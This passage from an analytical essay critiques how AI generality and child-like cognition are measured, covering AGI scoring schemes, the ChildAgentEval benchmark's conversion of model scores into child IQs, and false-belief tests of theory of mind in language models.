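| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
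| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the points require images or sound. Only 2 of the 10 points for working memory are for text. Another 2 are for sound, such as judging whether two tone sequences are the same, 4 are for images and video, and 2 are for tasks that combine them, such as watching for repeated pictures while listening for repeated sounds. Visual processing includes 3 points for producing images and short videos, and auditory processing includes 3 for how natural the model's voice sounds. General knowledge can also require sound,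 since the tester may play the start of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word.

A model earns many of its points by passing a threshold. To earn the 2 points for common sense, it must score more than 85 percent on a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge and more than 80 percent on one of everyday moral judgement. If it misses either threshold, it gets neither point.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and grade the answers by hand. They also advise rephrasing questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. They accept that this flexibility can lead two evaluators to different totals.

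### Who is the well-educated adult?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for naming a precise comparison group and using population norms. The praise for the comparison group is fair, but the praise for using norms is too generous, because many of the thresholds are exam grades or percentages on AI benchmarks. For example, to earn the 2 science points, a model needs the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. That grade often puts a student in about the top fifth, but only among those who chose to take the exam.

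Few well-educated adults would score 100 percent, because they would need those science grades plus calculus, geometry, one of four kinds of history, musical judgement and fast reactions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 percent represents someone "highly proficient" across the whole list, not just anyone with a college degree. GPT-5's 57 percent is therefore not 57 percent of a typical graduate's score, and working out the actual percentage would require giving graduates the test.

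This adult also speaks English and probably lives in the United States. Knowledge of English usage alone is worth 3 points, and the questions on current affairs include who the American president is. The team acknowledges this and suggests adapting the tests to other languages. Making those versions equally difficult would raise the same problems as it does for M3GIA's six.

*Definitional alignment* points out that the definition also doesn't say whether it is enough for a model to show an ability when prompted. An adult who knows that a contract has expired will usually mention it before a colleague signs. A model might correctly identify an expired contract in a test but never mention one at work.

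### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and at least 12 of those points came from new kinds of input and output: 6 in auditory processing, 4 in visual processing and 2 in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 as a text-only model, although GPT-4V, the version in M3GIA, could take images. The other 18 points came from reasoning (7), mathematics (6), reading and writing (4) and knowledge (1).

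Both models scored zero for storage because neither could reliably retain new information from one conversation to the next. Users work around this by putting everything relevant, such as a company's entire code, into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one. They argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They also count web search as a contortion because it compensates for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

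Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have improved a lot since. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, is 126 for GPT-4, 153 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and 162 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). These figures don't convert into AGI scores.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's commentary from September 2026, gives a better hint about individual abilities. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which earlier leading models scored about 1 percent. GPT-6 Astra would probably do better on reasoning than GPT-5, which received no points for adapting to unstated rules. But it kept nothing it learned in a game after the run ended, so this result would earn it no points for storage.

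### Adding up an uneven profile

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, each taken as a percentage, so a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics, and proposes stricter ways of combining the scores. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The strictest is the minimum, the score of the weakest ability.

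Suppose four models have the same total, a little below GPT-5's:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 54 in every ability | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| B: 60 in nine abilities, 0 in memory storage | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 59 in nine abilities, 9 in memory storage | 54 | 49 | 9 |
| D: 98 in five abilities, 10 in the other five | 54 | 31 | 10 |

All four have the same arithmetic mean. The geometric mean and the minimum both rank A first and B last, but they order C and D differently. The minimum ranks D above C because D's lowest score is 10 and C's is 9, even though D is weak in five abilities and C in only one.

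The best rule depends on what the score is for. Suppose a job requires all ten abilities one after another, and each score is the chance of completing that step. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the ten scores. The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as that product. Model B would never finish such a job. If a model gets many small jobs that each need one ability, the arithmetic mean gives the share it completes. Real work falls between these two cases, and a model that can keep notes in a file may get around a missing memory entirely.

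A single zero makes the geometric mean 0. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storage, so both have a geometric mean of 0 despite the huge difference between them. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny floor, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. (Fourati's total for GPT-5 is 58, one point above the current figure.) That 16 corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks, but a floor of 1 percent, which is just as defensible, would give about 39. If storage rose from zero to 30 percent, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

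Fourati's preferred measure averages over a whole family of rules:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, where low scores reduce the result even more. Averaging M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. This average also depends on the floor, and a floor of 1 percent would raise GPT-5's score to about 36.

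As support, Fourati notes that 24 is close to the 18 percent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that GPT-4's 7 is close to the 6 percent it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is very weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale and the comparison uses a different test for each model.

Fourati also cites the finding in psychology that scores on different abilities correlate. But this shows that people strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, not that a weakness in one limits the others. IQ tests add up subtest scores, so a high vocabulary score can make up for a low block design score.

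Like M3GIA's percentages of the human mean, the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. A model that scores 0 on storage passed none of the thresholds, but it may have come close to some of them. If easier tasks gave every model 10 extra points in every ability, A's geometric mean would rise from 54 to 64 and B's from 0 to 58.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a model that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore publish the score for each ability along with the total. They say they weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable.

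The choice of abilities can affect a score more than the choice of weights. Merging long-term storage and retrieval into a single ability, as older versions of CHC theory do, and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises GPT-5's score only from 57 to 61. Keeping only the five abilities that M3GIA covers (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and vision) raises it to 80.

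### Should the list come from human psychology?

The case for CHC theory is that it has been tested more than any other account of general ability. It rests on more than a century of factor analysis, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s. Using a list drawn up for another purpose also makes it harder to leave out abilities on which models do badly. The list includes memory storage, for example, and a model can do very well on law or mathematics exams without remembering anything from the day before.

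The most serious objection to the CHC list is that it describes how people differ. If a hundred adults take a test and all get full marks, their scores have a standard deviation of zero, and the correlation with any other test is undefined. Factor analysis can't assign such a test to an ability. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists when it is behind a box, so this knowledge will never show up as a factor, however much everyday thinking depends on it. The CHC list therefore leaves out the abilities that all people share, even though a machine might lack them and a test designer would forget to check for them.

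Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by including many tasks that are easy for almost any adult, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or whether a video shows something physically impossible. Still, the headings and their weights come from the human list, so a shared ability counts only if someone thought of it and found a heading for it.

The objection also applies to how much testing each ability needs. Testers can learn a lot about a person from a few tasks, because someone who can do hard algebra can almost certainly count the people in a photograph. That inference relies on how abilities correlate among people and on a normal human upbringing, so it may fail for a model.

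The score still has meaning as a checklist if the tasks are worth doing and the list has no large gaps. Using it this way doesn't require models to have a general factor or the human structure of abilities.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) built the list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* from a wider range of evidence: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computational models and studies of patients. This helps with abilities that everyone shares, because experiments can study a process that works the same way in all people, and brain damage can reveal an ability by removing it. Their taxonomy explicitly includes the knowledge that hidden objects continue to exist.

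Burnell and colleagues name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list metacognition or social cognition separately, though they test theory of mind under reasoning. They give speed 10 points, whereas Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty and would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

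They criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, mainly for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. People and models would get the same instructions, answer formats and tools. The questions would stay private to prevent contamination, and an outside party would check the tasks and the results.

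The score for each faculty is the percentage of people that the system outperforms. This avoids the arbitrary thresholds and the ratio problem, since "better than 70 percent of adults" has a clear meaning. The team gives no overall score but does describe some landmarks, such as beating the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do this. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it would still be well below half.

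Dropping the total also doesn't avoid the need to combine scores, because each faculty still needs one score from many tasks, and the method used can change that score greatly. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score from *A Definition of AGI* with a weighted geometric mean, it fell from 70 to 19 percent because of a single zero on a task worth one point. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open and suggest item response theory as one option.

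The two teams disagree most clearly about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search as a way of hiding a weak memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell's team concedes that this has odd results, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that a memory test means little if the system can look up the answers. The effect of tools can be large. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when OpenAI's own software, which improved the model's memory, ran it.

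The framework paper profiles three invented systems but contains no scores for real ones. To get the missing tests built, DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were due within a month, by 16 April 2026. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a blogger who won the executive-functions prize with a partner, zxsimon, describes how they developed their test. A month is enough to write a good task, but hardly enough to show that it isolates one faculty or to try it on a representative sample of adults.

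### Generality in the LAPITHS framework

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) also includes CHC theory in its framework, but the aim is to assess whether an AI system is plausible as a model of human thinking. Its main target is Centaur, a language model trained on over ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

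Generality makes up a quarter of their plausibility score. It covers five domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language, and a combined domain for the senses and movement. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 otherwise. The formula is

G = 0.5 × (mean of the first four) + 0.5 × (senses and movement)

A multimodal model with full marks for mathematics, reasoning and language, half marks for vision and no body would have a mean of 0.875 on the first four domains and a generality of 0.44. A system without any sensory or motor ability cannot score above 0.5, though it could in principle score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Da Pelo and colleagues justify the heavy weight on sensory and motor abilities by citing evidence that human thinking depends on having a body. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility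 of Computational Models* (2026) uses the same split to rate models of analogy and metaphor.

The measure gauges ability crudely. Its three grades leave little room to distinguish a weak model from a strong one, and it counts visual processing twice, as its own domain and as part of the senses. It omits memory and speed because Da Pelo and colleagues assign them to another part of the plausibility score, the part that compares performance with people's. That part has a term for response time but none specifically for memory, so memory counts only if the chosen benchmarks test it.

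The performance part also rewards similarity to people, so a model loses marks for being more accurate or faster than they are. An AGI score gives full credit to a model that does arithmetic instantly and without errors, but Da Pelo and colleagues would count the same performance as evidence that the model doesn't do arithmetic the way people do.

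## ChildAgentEval: converting a model's score into a child's IQ

Wechsler intelligence tests convert a person's score into an IQ using norms for their age. ChildAgentEval, a benchmark from May 2026, gives multimodal models ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) and converts their scores into IQs using the norms for a chosen age. GPT-5.4 gets an IQ of 131 when asked to act like a seven-year-old and 103 when asked to act like a 16-year-old, although it earns almost the same share of the points each time.

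The raw scores provide some evidence about whether a model can imitate a given age, but the IQs provide very little. The reasons were already apparent in an earlier study of a much simpler system.

### A verbal IQ for ConceptNet

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts that volunteers entered online. The database stores each fact as two concepts joined by a relation, such as "a fawn is a deer", and companion software ranks possible answers to a query.

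The team used the real test questions under licence, but these are secret, so all the published examples are invented ones of the same kind. ConceptNet couldn't handle the questions as an examiner would ask them, so the team wrote just under 500 lines of code to translate them. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code passed on the concepts "put sunscreen" and "summer" and accepted only answers about causes, uses, goals and the like. The top answer was that sunscreen is used for "box". ConceptNet did better when asked why people have refrigerators in their kitchens, answering that they are for storing food. It answered "blue" to almost every question about colour, so the team added a special routine for those questions.

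Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers according to the test manual. The table shows the scaled scores for a child who has just turned four. The average scaled score is 10.

| Subtest | Invented example | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both … | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
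| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

Three of the five subtests make up the verbal IQ. On the standard three (vocabulary, information and word reasoning), ConceptNet had an IQ of 100 when scored as a four-year-old, but the same answers gave it 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. The result also depended on the choice of subtests. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet was at the 79th percentile on its best three and the 21st on its worst three.

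In the paper, Ohlsson and colleagues say the large variation between subtests, along with common sense, strongly suggests that ConceptNet does not have a four-year-old's verbal abilities. The university's news site nevertheless headlined the result *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*. Sloan told UIC Today that in a child, scores this uneven might be "a symptom that something was wrong".

A spread from 7 to 13 isn't very unusual, though. If five subtests correlate at 0.6, the typical gap between a child's best and worst scores is 4 or 5 points. The wrong answers are better evidence that ConceptNet was unlike a child. One invented item described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A child who couldn't think of "lion" would probably at least name an animal.

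The scores were also fragile. An update that enlarged ConceptNet by about 5 percent cut its similarities score from 19 to 13, or two standard deviations. It still scored 19 when the marker could pick the best of its top five answers, so the right answers had only moved down the ranking.

Ohlsson and colleagues recommend children's IQ tests as one objective way to compare AI systems, partly because the tests include questions that are easy for people but were still hard for machines. This use is reasonable and doesn't require assigning a system an age.

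### What ChildAgentEval is for

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can behave like a child of a requested age, an ability it calls cognitive age alignment. The motivation is that tutoring systems for children may reason and explain like adults, which an eight-year-old can't follow. An agent acting as a seven-year-old should therefore score lower than one acting as a 16-year-old, and it should make the kinds of mistakes that seven-year-olds make. KidGym, the benchmark in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), also draws on a Wechsler test but measures what models can do rather than how well they match a given age.

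The motive only partly supports the goal. A good primary-school teacher knows what a seven-year-old can follow but doesn't have a seven-year-old's memory. Similarly, an agent could fail ChildAgentEval and still teach well.

The ten subtests cover four abilities:

| Ability | Subtests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge (Gc) | Similarities, vocabulary, comprehension |
| Working memory | Digit span, letter–number sequencing |
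| Visual reasoning (Gf and Gv together) | Block design, picture concepts, matrix reasoning |
| Processing speed | Coding, symbol search |

The agent takes the test in a web browser, where it clicks, types and selects answers. The requested age determines the first question of each subtest. An agent that starts at a higher level and fails the first two questions goes back to easier ones, and a subtest ends after a set number of scores of zero in a row. Software marks most of the answers. Two human raters give the open-ended answers 0, 1 or 2 points without knowing the model or the age.

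Shen and colleagues wrote new tasks because the publisher protects the originals, and child psychologists reviewed the new ones. The agent gets a list of the visible buttons and text boxes with each screenshot, so that a click in the wrong place doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. The benchmark uses the official norms as its human baseline because psychologists normally compare a child with a large published sample, not with a small control group recruited for the occasion.

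### Asking for an age

The prompt in the baseline condition only names an age, while in the other condition the agent also gets explicit constraints. To write these, Shen and colleagues measured vocabulary, sentence length and similar features in speech and writing by children aged 6 to 17. GPT-5.4 then turned the statistics and some samples into a "skill card" for each of four age bands. The resulting constraints limit the agent's vocabulary, its reasoning steps and the information it can carry from one page to the next.

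The table shows the percentage of all available points at the four ages, from youngest to oldest.

| Model | Age named in the prompt | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53, 49, 46, 52 | 41, 42, 49, 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37, 48, 44, 39 | 32, 38, 45, 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46, 47, 46, 44 | 36, 45, 47, 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31, 31, 28, 31 | 25, 25, 33, 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 32, 34, 29, 30 | 23, 23, 24, 28 |
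| Gemma 4 31B | 28, 29, 27, 25 | 23, 25, 27, 27 |

Naming an age did not make any model's scores rise steadily with age. With constraints, the scores of the four stronger models rose with age, apart from a couple of ties. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently capable model, since they saw no clear trend in the two weakest models, both open-weight. But those two models' scores never fell with age. They rose by 5 and 4 points from the youngest age to the oldest, compared with 9 to 13 for the stronger models, so the difference looks like one of degree.

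Each figure comes from a single run and has no confidence interval, so a gap of 4 points could easily be noise. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck, because four different scores would fall in ascending order by chance only one time in 24.

The constraints are instructions to use simpler words and shallower reasoning, and the marking scheme gives fewer points for concrete answers. Lower scores at young ages therefore mostly show that the models follow instructions, and do not establish that they think more like children. For GPT-5.4, only the knowledge score rose steadily with age, from 64 to 84 percent.

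Shen and colleagues also report that the model's language became more complex as the requested age rose, and they call this compelling evidence of an accurate simulation. But the language measure, as they acknowledge, comes from the same answers as the knowledge score, so it adds little evidence. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that current agents mainly imitate "child-like surface features".

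### From 53 percent to an IQ of 131

None of these comparisons needs norms. Norms are needed for a stricter test of whether an agent acting as a seven-year-old performs like an average child of that age. Such an agent would score about 100 overall and on each ability. Shen and colleagues report z-scores, and the table shows GPT-5.4's converted to the IQ scale.

| | Asked to act 7 | Asked to act 16 | Constrained to ages 15–17 |
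|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Knowledge | 180 | 137 | 139 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 | 167 |
| Visual reasoning | 70 | 52 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 | 52 |
| Full-scale IQ | 131 | 103 | 101 |

Between the first two columns, the model's performance changes much less than that of the children it is compared with. This is clearest in working memory, where GPT-5.4 got every item right at both ages, but its score still fell from 180 to 167 because a perfect result is less exceptional among 16-year-olds. In visual reasoning, its average across the three subtests was 19 percent at age 7 and 21 percent at age 16, yet the index fell by 18 points. Knowledge is a mixed case because the model also did somewhat worse on the test itself, with its vocabulary score dropping from 93 to 78 percent.

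The requirement is steep in the WISC-V, a later edition of the test. According to *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a child who has just turned seven needs 32 points on similarities for a scaled score of 19, and a child who has just turned 11 needs 42.

GPT-5.4's full-scale IQ of 131 doesn't describe any of its abilities, since the closest index score is 49 points away. At age 16, its IQ is 103 and the closest index score is 34 points away. The IQ is calculated from the sum of all ten subtest scores, not by averaging the four indexes. According to Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* page, a child who scores 65 on every index gets a full-scale IQ of 57, because doing that badly on everything is rarer than doing that badly on one ability. But a high score can still make up for a low one, as it can in the AGI score.

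Compensation is less of a problem for most children, because their abilities correlate and the total is usually close to the parts. For the exceptions, *General Ability Index* (Saklofske, Weiss and colleagues, 2005), the publisher's guide to an alternative score, advises examiners to describe the differences between abilities as well. It cites a suggestion that a gap is unusual if fewer than 10 to 15 percent of children have one as large. GPT-5.4's working memory and visual reasoning scores differ by 110 points at age 7. The alternative score leaves out working memory and speed, which helps with children who are weak in those areas. It wouldn't help with GPT-5.4, because it would still combine a knowledge score of 180 with a visual reasoning score of 70.

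The last column of the table is the most misleading. With the constraints, GPT-5.4 has an IQ of 101, close to the average for a 16-year-old, but its four indexes are on average 50 points away from 100. That average distance was 46 points when the prompt only named the age, so the constraints moved the individual abilities further from the target even though they brought the full-scale IQ closer to it. The distance of each ability from 100 is therefore a better measure of alignment with an age than the full-scale IQ.

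### Whether the norms apply

A norm table converts points on a particular set of questions into scaled scores, but ChildAgentEval uses different questions. In the WISC-V tables, a child who has just turned seven gets a scaled score of 18 for 23 correct matrices and 22 for 26, so three items are worth more than a standard deviation at that level. If the new matrices are slightly easier than the originals, so that the same child solves three more of them, the table will overstate the child's ability by that much.

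The reviewing psychologists could judge whether the new tasks looked suitable for an age, but finding out how many of them an average seven-year-old would solve requires testing children. Shen and colleagues are right that published norms are better than a small control group, but only if the test taker answers the questions the norms are based on. Even a modest sample of children who took both versions would allow a rough conversion.

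Another problem is that the scores of 180 lie beyond the scale's usual range. Ordinary Wechsler subtest scores stop at 19, and in the tables from Saklofske and colleagues the alternative score stops at 160, even for a child with top marks on all six subtests. The publisher has issued extended norms for highly gifted children, which go up to 28 on subtests and 210 on composites in the WISC-V. There is a similar set for the WISC-IV, the edition that ChildAgentEval follows. A score of 180 must come from such a table or from extrapolation.

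Very little data from children supports such a score. According to Pearson, the WISC-IV norms are based on 200 children in each age group, while Raiford and colleagues expect only one child in 20 million to have a full-scale IQ of 180 or more. They tested 108 highly gifted children on the WISC-V, and the highest working-memory index was 162 on the extended scale.

In ChildAgentEval, 180 also seems to be a ceiling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both get 180 for knowledge at age 7, although one scored 93 percent on vocabulary and the other 81. With the ordinary limit of 19 per subtest, GPT-5.4's IQ of 131 would probably be lower as well, so the total depends partly on the choice of how far to extend the scale.

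The stopping rule may also distort the scores. When the prompt only named an age, Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge index was 104 at age 7, 167 at age 10, 133 at age 13 and 106 at age 16. Its vocabulary scores at those ages were 12, 79, 75 and 24 percent. Acting younger can't explain the low scores, since the model did almost as badly at 16 as at 7. A few zeros in a row near the start of the subtest would explain them, because the test would then have ended before the model reached most of the words. The rule has little effect on children's scores, since children who fail several easier questions would rarely solve the later, harder ones, but a model that fails the easier questions may still solve harder ones.

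The block design scores are also questionable. No model scored above 15 percent at any age, with or without constraints, not even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 82 percent on picture concepts at age 7. In the original test, children build a pattern from coloured blocks. The browser version replaces the physical moves with choices among numbered elements, which may be part of why it is so hard.

### Memory and speed in a browser

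Digit span tests children's memory because they can't hear the digits again once the examiner has said them. Pearson describes repeating the digits forwards as mainly a test of short-term auditory memory, and repeating them backwards as a test of manipulating information in temporary storage. A language model can normally reread its input, so it can copy out a string of digits without storing them. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the sequences on separate pages. GPT-5.4 still got everything right at every age, which suggests that the digits remained available to it in some form.

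One constraint is a memory mask, which removes or corrupts information as the agent moves between pages. It had no effect on GPT-5.4's digit span, which stayed at 100 percent even in the youngest band. It did affect Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose working-memory index was 122 in the youngest band, 127 and 132 in the next two, and 167 in the oldest. These scores reflect the strength of the mask more than the model's memory. Shen and colleagues accept that the mask is an external limit on information and doesn't reproduce the way people forget.

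ChildAgentEval also acknowledges that processing speed means something different for an agent than for a child. In the coding subtest, a child copies symbols against the clock, and the score depends on how quickly the child looks, decides and writes. The agent's score depends on how long it takes to send a screenshot to the model, wait for a reply and carry out the click. If that takes six seconds, the agent can give 20 answers in two minutes. If faster servers cut the time to three seconds, it could give 40, and the same model would get a higher IQ.

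### The same profile on a real Wechsler test

Despite these problems, the uneven profile is probably real. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on questions adapted from the adult Wechsler test itself, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. The models' verbal and working-memory scores were often at or above the 99th percentile, and several models reached the test's ceiling of 150 for working memory. In perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an index of 81, and the other five models scored below the 1st percentile. The study has no speed score because the team left out the subtests that require drawing or handling objects.

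They also tested whether low visual scores reflect poor reasoning. They wrote algebra problems about balanced scales in two versions, one in words and one in pictures, and gave them to successive generations of Gemini models. The models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Since the mathematics was the same, at least part of the difficulty must come from extracting information from the image. ChildAgentEval's visual reasoning index combines this ability with reasoning, so a reader can't tell from an index of 70 which one is weak.

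Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that human norms are inadequate for tracking models because too many scores fall at the top or bottom of the scale. Their replacement test uses memory sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of nine in the adult Wechsler test, and scores each model against other models. This can distinguish two strong models, but without children's scores for comparison, it can't show whether an agent performs like a child of its intended age.

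## False-belief stories: the claim that a model reasons like a six-year-old

The best-known claim that a model performs like a child rests on one kind of story, the false-belief task, whereas ChildAgentEval uses ten subtests and a table of norms to match a model with an age. Kosinski (2023; final version in PNAS, 2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Psychologists use these tasks to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe.

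GPT-4's results are hard to explain by guessing or a single simple rule. The comparison with six-year-olds has much less support, because Kosinski scored the model and the children differently, and the age at which children pass these tests varies by more than two years between places.

### What the task shows in children

In the classic story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the move. A child who says "the drawer" is answering from her own knowledge instead of Maxi's.

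The belief has to be false for the test to work. If the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, a child who ignored what Maxi believed and named the chocolate's location would still answer correctly. Another common version uses a crayon box with sweets inside. The child looks in the box and then says what Mary, who hasn't looked, will think it contains.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of such tasks. At two and a half, children got more than 80 percent of the questions wrong. Guessing between two answers would give 50 percent, so they were consistently naming the real location rather than guessing. Children averaged 50 percent correct at 44 months and were clearly above chance by age four. The odds of a right answer were multiplied by 2.94 with each year of age, so at 56 months they were 2.94 to 1, or about 75 percent.

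A child may also say "the drawer" because she has lost track of the story. Experimenters therefore ask control questions about where Maxi put the chocolate and where it is now, and often exclude children who get them wrong. In the studies that Wellman and colleagues relied on most, children answered 98 percent of the control questions correctly.

A child might also pass the Maxi story by following the rule that anyone who leaves the room will look in the wrong place, without thinking about what Maxi believes. True-belief versions can detect this. In these, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate before he leaves, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

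### Kosinski's 40 tasks

The classic stories are probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones, 20 of each type. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees it is full of … (popcorn), which checks whether the model tracks the bag's actual contents. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of … (chocolate).

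Each story had three true-belief controls. In Sam's story, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in the original story and its three controls, making eight scenarios with two completions each. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 completions right. Guessing at random between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 tries.

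GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved eight. The controls lowered older models' scores sharply. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20 percent when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent, which is good evidence that it wasn't just answering as if the character is always wrong.

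Kosinski compared GPT-4 with children using averages from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. But those averages are percentages of single false-belief questions answered correctly, while GPT-4's 75 percent is the percentage of tasks on which it got all 16 answers right. A test taker with a 95 percent chance of getting each answer right would solve only 44 percent of Kosinski's tasks, if the answers were independent. The stricter scoring therefore matches GPT-4 to a younger age than the children's scoring would.

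The choice of age errs in the other direction. On the pooled curve, the average child gets 75 percent right at 56 months and about 93 percent at six years. These two errors may partly cancel, but no children took Kosinski's 40 tasks, so it is unclear how many a six-year-old would solve.

The age assigned to the model has also changed with the scoring. In an earlier version of the paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3-davinci-002 solved 70 percent of the tasks and matched six-year-olds. In the final version, the same model solved 5 percent.

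GPT-4's pattern of results didn't closely match children's either. It solved 90 percent of the tasks about mislabelled containers and 60 percent of those about moved objects, whereas Wellman and colleagues found that children do equally well on both. Kosinski suggests that a single ability drives both, because scores on the two types correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models. However, the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so the correlation may only reflect their wide range of quality, as in M3GIA.

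### Ullman's alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper by changing two of its stories. One was the popcorn story, and in the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. After each change, the character no longer has a reason to hold the false belief. The table shows how much probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer.

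| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
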